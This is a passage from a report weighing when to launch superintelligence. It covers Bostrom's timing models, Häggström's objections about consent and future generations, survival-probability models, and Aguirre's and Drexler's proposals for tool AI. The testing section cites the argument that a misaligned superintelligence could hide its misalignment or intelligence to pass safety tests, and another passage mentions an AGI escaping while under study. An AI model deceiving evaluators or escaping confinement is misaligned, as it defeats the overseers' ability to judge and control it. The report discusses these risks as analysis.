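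Adding the changes one at a time to the main example gives:

| Version of the model | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| And life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| And risk aversion of 0.26 | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The waits in the four versions differ by only a few years, and in each version people accept at least a one-in-seven chance of extinction when they launch.

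### A pause once AGI exists

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. In his first scenario, AGI is available immediately, and the risk falls as follows. The last column applies his rates to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

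| Time after AGI exists | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 34.8% |
| Next year | 25% | 26.1% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 20.2% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

In Bostrom's model, the best policy is to launch at once if the starting risk is 1 per cent. The best pause is 3.6 months at a risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years at 80 per cent or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of his assumed periods of progress ends, so his finding that a pause should last months or a few years largely reflects how long he assumes fast progress will last. He gives reasons for expecting a burst of fast progress but has no measurements of its size or length.

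Bostrom then considers what happens if people can also speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose AGI is five years away by default, the risk of launching today would be 50 per cent, and research on weaker systems removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The best plan would be to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. AGI would then launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed, at a risk of 26 per cent. Waiting the full five years and then pausing for just as long would reduce the risk to 20 per cent, but in the model the extra deaths during those years outweigh that reduction. The case for hurrying is weaker when research on weaker systems reduces risk faster or the starting risk is higher. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best launch date is 2.2 years after AGI would have arrived by default.

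Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly to AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

The policy depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that the burst of progress is equally large however quickly developers reach AGI, so years of preparation do nothing to help researchers make use of it. The second is that a finished system cannot hurt anyone until someone launches it. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, only a gradual spread of more capable systems. If an AGI could escape or do serious damage while researchers were still studying it, some of the risk would begin as soon as the system existed, before the pause could reduce it, and rushing to build AGI would be more dangerous than the model assumes.

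The world might also become more dangerous during the pause, for instance if AI systems just short of AGI helped people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, the best pause in the first scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months at a starting risk of 20 per cent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years at 80 per cent. Medicine that arrived before AGI and lowered the death rate would lengthen the best pause.

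### Testing the system first

Bostrom also considers a case in which, unlike in the models above, people don't know how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another 20 per cent of the remaining risk. If the current risk is 30 per cent, the system has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test.

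By the first test, about two months into the first scenario, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent. Under Bostrom's updating rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. Repeated failures are a strong warning, but a single pass is weak evidence of safety because quite dangerous systems often pass.

With testing, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. In the first scenario, systems whose true initial risk was 1 per cent launch after 1.4 years on average, while those that started at 99 per cent launch after 8.9 years. Testing lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others. It always raises expected utility, but never by more than 3.6 per cent. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests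 are rare and insensitive, and notes that real tests might also guide further safety work.

Real tests could also be less reliable than those in his model, where a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail. Writing about Amodei in *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence. The most dangerous systems might then be the most likely to pass, and a run of passes would be a poor reason to launch.

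### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom's main results assume that everyone has 40 years left to live. If we put other life expectancies into the formula for the main example, someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months and accept a 48 per cent risk. Someone with 20 years left should wait 4.3 years, and someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is down to 13 per cent. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are healthy and comfortable.

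Many philosophers hold prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should favour shorter waits than his main results suggest, because the worst off tend to gain most from an early launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he argues that this does not leave their people with more time to wait, because people in rich countries live enough longer to have more years left on average.

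The argument changes if having already lived a long life makes someone better off. Bostrom tests this idea with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less. He examines more closely what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond it adds little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed AI launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one, so it becomes best to wait much longer.

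Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to keep living, but weaker evidence about whether anyone would value life as much after 800 years as after 80.

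The prioritarian case, like Jones's case for faster growth, also needs the benefits to reach the worst off.

### How fast people really die

The calculations in this subsection are this report's own, using Bostrom's formula.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high for the present. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, it implies about 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the population. The rate is too high because he spreads deaths evenly over time. If people have an average of 40 years left, this means one in forty dies every year from the start, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now.

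With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the launch threshold in the main example falls from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent, and the wait grows from about 9 years to about 20. But 0.75 per cent is too low for the later years, because the model follows a fixed group of people with no births, and their death rate rises as they age. The correct threshold and wait therefore lie somewhere between these figures. One way to estimate them is to start the death rate at 0.75 per cent and let it rise by just under 4 per cent a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years.

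| Death rate before launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch | Wait if risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 9.4 years | 18.6% | None |
| 0.75%, rising | About 15 years | About 10% | About 3.5 years |
| 0.75%, constant | About 20 years | About 6% | About 5 years |

If the risk starts at 5 per cent, launching at once is still best in all three versions. If it starts higher, a more realistic death rate makes the best wait considerably longer, even for people who care only about those now alive.

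The exact length of life after launch matters much less, provided it is long. If success gave people 200 years instead of 1,400, the wait in the main example would grow only from 9.4 years to about 11. If it gave them 60 years, the wait would be almost 20. A gap between the launch and the new medicine also has little effect on the timing. If the medicine took ten years to arrive, many people would die before getting it, but the gap would be the same whenever the launch took place, so the threshold would hardly move.

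### Whether people want this gamble, and who may take it

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own views about AI, calls the paper's attitude reckless. He objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's wellbeing and leaves out much of what they want, including the good of future generations, which many people care about. He suspects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of a thousand years, would think the question mad rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent.

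Bostrom thinks people's wishes for one another roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. This argument covers only people who are already alive. When online critics pressed him about future people, Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. His critics replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

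Häggström's example of a 95 per cent risk comes from the most extreme results. In the model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if nobody discounts the future and safety research makes no progress. Once Bostrom includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion, never launching is best at a risk of 80 or 95 per cent if the risk cannot fall. Launching immediately is still best at 50 per cent under those conditions, so the milder version of Häggström's complaint stands.

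Häggström's other objection is that it would be wrong to launch superintelligence without people's informed consent, which he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He rejects as paternalistic the argument that people misjudge their own interests and would agree to an early launch if they thought clearly. He accepts some kinds of paternalism, but not one that imposes a large risk of death on everybody.

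In the surgery comparison, the surgeon needs the patient's permission, and one patient's decision does not put any other patient on the operating table. Bostrom's formulas do not address consent, because they calculate what would benefit people on average, not who is entitled to decide for them. Häggström's majority rule also has drawbacks. A majority could impose a risk of death on people who had refused it, or deny a dying person a chance they wanted to take. Refusing is still easier for humanity as a whole to reverse, because people can vote again later, but that would not help those who die in the meantime.

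### Killing 97 per cent for certain

Like Jones, Bostrom treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to killing the same share of people for certain, as he notes in a footnote. One reader objected with the example of a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now, so the launch-or-never model would favour the launch, though almost everyone would find it horrifying. The reader argued that Bostrom's gamble, a 97 per cent chance of total extinction, is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave no one to carry on, while the certain launch would leave 3 per cent of humanity.

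Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, and he built the later models because it omits so much. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the results are the same on paper. He pointed out that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would count against a deal that kills most people and greatly benefits a few.

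The reader answered that the later models have the same problem, though with smaller numbers. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and 5 per cent progress a year, launch in the timing model comes when the risk is still 32 per cent. By the model's accounting, that is no worse than killing 32 per cent of people for certain to benefit the rest.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress is more useful to a government deciding whether to stop AI companies than to the companies themselves, which would be building and launching the dangerous system. The appeal to equality is weaker still, because taken far enough it would mean preferring that everyone die rather than that a few survive. Bostrom makes a stronger point when he says that an increase in average life expectancy does not make a choice acceptable. But that point also limits what his other results can justify, since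 he reaches those too by adding up gains and losses across people, without asking whether it is permissible to impose them.

### A conditional result read as advice

Bostrom says several times that his conclusions are conditional. He warns at the start of the paper's online version that a decision about timing would have to account for other important factors, and he writes near the end that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire.

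Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as support for racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström thinks a writer is responsible for which calculations he publishes now and which he leaves for later.

There are already signs of the reading he fears. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract, including its statement that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The abstract mentions the person-affecting view, but only readers who know the term can see how much that view excludes. In the same month, Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) presented the paper as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration".

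Bostrom defended himself by pointing to his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, which he thought made the assumption plain. A critic answered that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the subtitle that the paper ignores it. Bostrom also invites the practical reading by following his disclaimer about policy with a possible practical upshot, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the PDF, he writes that "it becomes clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the online version he writes that this "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits his results better, since a more realistic death rate alone adds years to the best wait.

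## What waiting costs when future generations count

On the impersonal view, the deaths that determine the results of Bostrom's recent calculations matter much less. If everyone alive today died of old age during a long delay, their descendants could still build superintelligence. But humanity would lose time by waiting, and far fewer people live in each year without advanced technology than could have lived with it. Bostrom (2003) tried to measure that loss in *Astronomical Waste*, more than twenty years before he built his person-affecting models.

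### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. With one such computer at each star, 10³⁸ simulated people could live at once. If each lives for a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

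Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could hasten or delay their settlement by decades at most. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a rise of one percentage point in the chance of extinction would reduce that future by 10 million years on average, whereas a year's delay would lose one year. Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible should therefore aim to minimise existential risk.

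The trade is this lopsided only if the survivors can expect a very long future. If they still faced a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, their future would last 1,000 years on average, and reducing the risk of extinction now by one percentage point would be worth ten years of delay. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this kind of objection in a paper summarised by Riley Harris. He finds that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore also have to argue that the danger will pass.

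Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers the view that only existing lives count. On this view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster he compares with world poverty and disease. But if living people had even a 1 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy the settled universe, those who hold this view would have strong reasons to want both safety and speed, and would have to balance them. In 2026 he modelled that balance. Häggström calls the models' focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, who had planned to cover the impersonal side as well but says that work "might never get done".

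### When to launch if only survival matters

A simple model from 2021 supplies much of the missing calculation. Its only goal is to maximise humanity's chance of getting through the arrival of superintelligence. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard h, the yearly chance of extinction from everything else, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The launch risk p falls from p₀ at a rate r, as in Bostrom's timing model, and a successful launch removes all the other dangers too. If people launch after t years, humanity survives with probability

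e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by r × p. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard, which costs h × (1 − p), since dying early matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The best moment comes when these are equal:

p* = h/(r + h)

This is Bostrom's 2026 threshold, with humanity's yearly extinction risk replacing a person's yearly risk of death, and assuming no deaths after a successful launch.

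In the main example from Bostrom's models, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its value each year. If h is 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 0.94 per cent, which the risk takes about 38 years to reach. The last column gives the life expectancy of people alive today, calculated as Bostrom does, with a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance humanity survives | Life expectancy today |
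|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| After 9.4 years | 18.6% | 81% | 910 years |
| After 20 years | 6.1% | 92% | 813 years |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | About 560 years |
| After 100 years | Almost none | 90% | About 150 years |

The last 18 years of the 38-year wait raise humanity's chance of survival by only about three percentage points, but they reduce the life expectancy of people alive today by almost a third. Someone who cares about both would find the first 20 years much easier to accept than the last 18.

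In the model, people should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous the launch, because a constant background hazard would otherwise kill humanity in the end. If that hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting 693 years. Waiting longer than that is worse than launching today at a 50 per cent risk, even if the later launch would be perfectly safe. But if superintelligence left the other dangers in place, waiting would not reduce humanity's chance of survival, and there would be no reason in the model to launch.

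### How dangerous the world is without superintelligence

The background risk matters as much as the moral view. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each add about 1 in 1,000. Together with natural pandemics, these come to about 0.003 per cent a year. Future technologies are much more dangerous, with engineered pandemics and other human-made risks besides AI adding about 8 per cent over the century, or close to 0.1 per cent a year if spread evenly.

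The next table keeps the 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, and changes only the yearly cost of waiting.

| What waiting exposes people to | Yearly rate | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural causes, war and environmental damage | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| Extinction, including from future technologies | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Extinction in a much more dangerous world | 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |
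| Ordinary deaths at today's rate | 0.75% | 6.6% | 19 years |
| Ordinary deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |

People who count only the living want to launch much sooner than people who also count future generations, because ordinary deaths are far more frequent than extinctions are likely to be. The two views differ less when the extinction risk is high, because people alive today would face that risk on top of ordinary mortality. At an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, people alive today should wait about 12 years, and humanity as a whole should wait about 17. At 0.1 per cent, the two waits differ by about 20 years.

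A government might also use a higher rate than humanity should. If it saw a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would accept a launch risk of up to 8.7 per cent. If a new safety technique lowered the risk from 12 per cent to 8, this government would launch, even though humanity should still wait. The technique would increase the danger to everyone if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was much lower.

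Most of the danger from new technologies may arrive with particular inventions, such as cheap tools for designing viruses, so spreading it evenly over a century is also crude. An aligned superintelligence could help people handle those inventions if it were built first, but building it early leaves less time for alignment research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* therefore favours what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect people. If governments could delay dangerous biotechnology as well as AI, a long wait would be much less risky.

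### Whether progress brings the end closer

Progress produces the technologies that threaten humanity. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, jumped ahead by one year. Economists usually assume that this would make people better off at every later date. Ord replies that humanity's future must end at some point, and that the value of the jump depends on what causes that end.

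Suppose that quality of life rises by one unit a year, from 1 this year to 100 in humanity's last year. If we value the future by adding up all the years, as Ord does in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the total is 5,050. Now suppose that progress jumps ahead by a year, so humanity skips the year worth 1. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, humanity gains a final year worth 101 and the total rises to 5,150. If progress itself causes the end, for instance through a weapon that somebody was always going to invent, the end comes a year earlier, so no year is gained and the total falls to 5,049.

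Ord argues that historical evidence of rising living standards cannot settle whether faster progress is good, because it doesn't show whether progress has also shortened humanity's future. He doesn't claim that progress is bad. Progress might lengthen that future by protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes, but he notes that natural risk is small and that progress seems to be adding larger risks of its own. A society that discounts the future might still prefer faster progress, even if it shortened humanity's future. Ord finds that defence troubling because it rests on caring less about the people who live last.

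The example also shows a limit to Ord's argument. The possible gain is 100 units and the possible loss is one, so the jump would be worth taking on average even if there were a 95 per cent chance that progress would cause the end. Ord leaves the size of the stakes in each case for further work.

Faster AI development, by contrast, does not move everything forward together. If AI advances by a year while alignment research stays where it is, people launch a more dangerous system. That raises the chance that humanity ends early, as well as changing when it would end. On Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, even a small increase in that chance would outweigh the benefit of getting everything a year sooner.

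### The case against pausing

One critic of pausing, who takes a utilitarian view of future generations, rejects the assumption so far that an AI takeover would mean the loss of everything. Unlike an asteroid that destroyed all complex life and left nothing of value, AIs that killed or displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If they were conscious or had preferences, a utilitarian should count their lives too. The critic argues that people who call this outcome an astronomical loss rely on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism doesn't support.

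Others reply that nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious, and that calling their civilisation as valuable as ours is a strong claim. They add that future humans will share much of our biology and culture, so they are more likely to care about what we care about. The critic answers that AIs trained on human writing may share much of that culture too, and that without evidence we should suspend judgement rather than assume their future would be worse.

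Someone who suspends judgement about the value of an AI civilisation must still decide when to launch, and the survival model can show how much the best date depends on that value. Suppose an AI civilisation would keep a share a of the value of a human one. The launch risk then counts as (1 − a) × p. With a at 50 per cent, the best wait in the main example falls from 38 years to 31. With a at 90 per cent it is still 16 years, and launching at once is best only above about 98 per cent. The critic's argument therefore works only if AI civilisation would be about as good as human civilisation on average. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be worthless or as good as ours should set a at 50 per cent and wait 31 years, but there is no utilitarian reason to wait if the even odds are between worthless and twice as good, because a then averages 100 per cent.

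The critic also doubts that a pause would lead to better AI. Developers might use the time to align systems with existing prejudices or to protect those already in power, and enforcing a pause could require surveillance and heavy state control. This objection is more damaging to the case for waiting, because if a pause does nothing to lower the risk, r is zero and launching at once is best on both moral views. Defenders of a pause therefore have to show how people would use the time to lower the risk.

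The last part of the case concerns people alive today. Suppose AI carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction, and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die each year of the pause, for a total of 680 million, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population. If AI could have saved them, the pause would lose far more living people than the one-point cut in risk would save in expectation. One defender of slowing down accepted that a pause harms living people on balance if it removes less than about one percentage point of risk a year, but expected it to remove more. In Bostrom's main example, ten years of research lowers the risk from 50 per cent to 17, a reduction that easily outweighs the same number of deaths. Like Jones and Bostrom, the critic assumes that the medicine arrives at once.

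People also disagree about whether these deaths count as a harm caused by the pause. Some argue that a patient who dies before anyone finds a cure is killed by the disease, not by whoever slowed the research. Others compare the pause to forcibly stopping a surgeon from operating, which does harm the patient. The dispute affects whom we should blame, but not how many people die.

### Deciding between the two views

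Many people give some weight to both moral views. In the main example, with Bostrom's death rate, they have to choose between waiting about 9 years for the sake of the living and waiting 38 years for the sake of humanity as a whole. They could act on whichever view seems more likely to be right. That rule is simple, but someone whose confidence in the impersonal view rose from 49 to 51 per cent would then want to wait about 29 years longer.

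Another method is to count lives and weight each view by its probability. The impersonal view then dominates at almost any probability. Bostrom's biological estimate allows for 10²³ people at a time, more than ten trillion times today's population, so even a one-in-a-million chance that the impersonal view is right would favour waiting about 38 years. The critic of pausing thinks any moral framework that makes the living count for almost nothing is mistaken. Many people who want to protect future generations would also hesitate to let such a small probability decide the question.

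A third method gives each view a fixed influence, whatever number of lives it counts. We can score every launch date as a percentage of the best result on each view and then average the scores:

| Weight on the impersonal view | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 years |
| 50% | About 15 years |
| 90% | About 28 years |

This avoids the extreme results, but the choice of scale is arbitrary because the two views have no common unit. If we instead score each date by how much it improves on launching now, the best wait at equal weights falls from about 15 years to about 12.

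Someone unsure which view is right can still act on what they have in common. In the main example, both views favour waiting for at least the first nine years, and longer with a more realistic death rate. Both also favour faster safety research, which makes the moral disagreement less important. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be about 4 years under Bostrom's model and 8 under the survival model. If it removed only 1 per cent, the best choice would be to launch at once under Bostrom's model and to wait about 170 years under the survival model.

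When the starting risk is low, the views differ from the beginning. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people who count only the living should launch immediately, while those who want to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait about 16 years.

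## Whether AI's benefits can be had without superintelligence

Delaying superintelligence leads to more deaths only if the medicine that would have prevented them has to come from superintelligence. In Jones's model, an AI that halves the death rate justifies an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent, assuming nothing safer can do the same. If safer tools could achieve half of that reduction, cutting the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, superintelligence would add only the other half, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 14 per cent. If safer tools could achieve nine-tenths of the reduction, the acceptable risk would be about 3 per cent.

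### The combination Aguirre would prohibit

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI. He describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without people), generality (how many kinds of task they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do them). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold performs at an expert level in one field, and the original GPT-4 was general but, in his view, neither autonomous nor expert. A system strong in all three could replace people, and he thinks nobody could control one that exceeded human ability. He would prohibit that combination and build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three or comes with guarantees of human control.

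Aguirre's main instrument is a limit on computing power, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the total limit allows roughly 50 times as much. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, or one five-millionth of the limit. The speed limit is tighter. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed about 10²⁰ FLOP a second to solve certain puzzles as fast as a person. At that efficiency, the speed limit would rule out Amodei's millions of copies working together at ten or more times human speed.

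Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips. The chips could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips, and stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence. He wants the United States to act first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries.

Below the caps, he relies on liability and licensing. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody had been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The licensing rules would also depend on the three properties. (A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.)

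| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on risk and an off-switch nobody can remove |
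| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps might not work for long. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold every year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps, which would then apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips.

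The licensing rules would also affect existing products. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so. Judging by METR's results, Claude Mythos Preview may already be strong in all three properties. If so, his rules would require guarantees that no developer can yet give.

Aguirre expects large benefits from AI even without superintelligence. He would give biologists and chemists better tools instead of building millions of digital scientists. He quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that models no bigger than GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. He admits that curing every disease and ending ageing would take longer, but says almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited. That is true only of a short delay, because about a fifth of the people now alive will die within twenty years if death rates rise as today's population ages.

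### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes getting the same capability from a large collection of AI services instead of a single agent. Each service does a particular job within a fixed time and budget. A translation program, for example, needs to know a great deal about the world, but its only job is to translate. Drexler argues that systems have reason to protect themselves and gather resources when they pursue open-ended goals, but not when they do bounded jobs, however intelligent they are.

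Drexler treats the improvement of AI as another set of services. Some systems would propose new algorithms, others would test them, and people would direct how to apply the results. No system would have to rewrite itself. Since the collection could also create new services, it could eventually do anything a general agent could. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this to how institutions run large projects. Competing models would draft plans, people would choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems would carry out the work, and monitors would look for problems.

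Drexler expects these services to reach superintelligent levels, so he is proposing superintelligence without an agent that pursues its own aims. Aguirre wants to stop well before superintelligence. If Drexler is right, people could pursue transcendence as well as abundance without building the kind of agent they fear. But extremely capable systems would already be running by the time people discovered a mistake in his view.

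Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that services might interact and together behave like an agent nobody designed. Services would also make dangerous agents easier to build, and he thinks someone probably will build one unless others prevent it. One critic argues that dividing the work among services doesn't avoid the alignment problem, because either every service is too weak to matter or one of them is capable enough to pose the whole problem again.

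Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. He has since accepted that this weakens his argument that general agents are harder to build than services. He still thinks the services model fits how people use AI, because they adapt general models to particular tasks.

### What specialised systems have delivered

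AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can bring benefits without superintelligence. It is a narrow system that predicts proteins' shapes, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a regular prediction contest, gave teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not published. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

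AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Few other fields have so much reliable data and such a clear way to check an answer. Knowing a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a medicine. Researchers still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein and show in trials that it helps patients.

Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson and colleagues (2024) report that it beat programs built for only one of those jobs. The broader system was better even within one branch of biology, although it was still nowhere near general AI.

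*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites AlphaFold in support of "scientist AI", a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world without acting to change it. AlphaFold is weak support because it answers one kind of question, while a scientist AI would have to answer almost any kind. It shows that a narrow system can be very useful, but it is little evidence of whether a general one would stay passive.

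### What general models have delivered

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a fairly direct comparison of specialised and general AI. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini read the problems in English and solved five within the contest's time limit, earning a gold-medal score from the Olympiad's own graders. DeepMind had given the model a collection of worked solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. AlphaProof kept one advantage, because a computer could check its formal proofs, while experts had to read Gemini's.

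General models have kept improving at mathematics. In March 2025 Aguirre cited a reported score of 25 per cent for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026 QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier. By then Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all the problems and corrected the set. People wrote these problems and already knew the answers, so the scores measure skill at solving problems but not at choosing which ones are worth solving.

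The evidence in biology is weaker. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which several copies of Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It suggested drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory, but this doesn't show that they would help patients. In another test, researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, it produced a top-ranked answer that matched what they had found in years of unpublished experiments. But the researchers had chosen the question, and the system had access to one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer.

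METR's independent tests show rapid progress on long software tasks. These tasks have clear goals, and models fail half of them at the task length METR quotes for each model, so the results don't show that a model could run a whole project unsupervised. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads comes closer to showing that, but it covers supervised work and relies on ratings made inside the company.

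These results weaken the case for relying on narrow systems, but none of them required superintelligence. They suggest that general models well short of superintelligence can provide many of AI's benefits. Keeping models at that level is difficult because a model that helps with AI research also speeds up the development of its successors. The software results suggest that this has already begun.

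### Why tools turn into agents

General systems are popular partly because a company can give one a new job by writing instructions, while a narrow system usually needs new data and training. Even a narrow job may require broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars, which need a wide understanding of the world before they are reliable enough to be safe.

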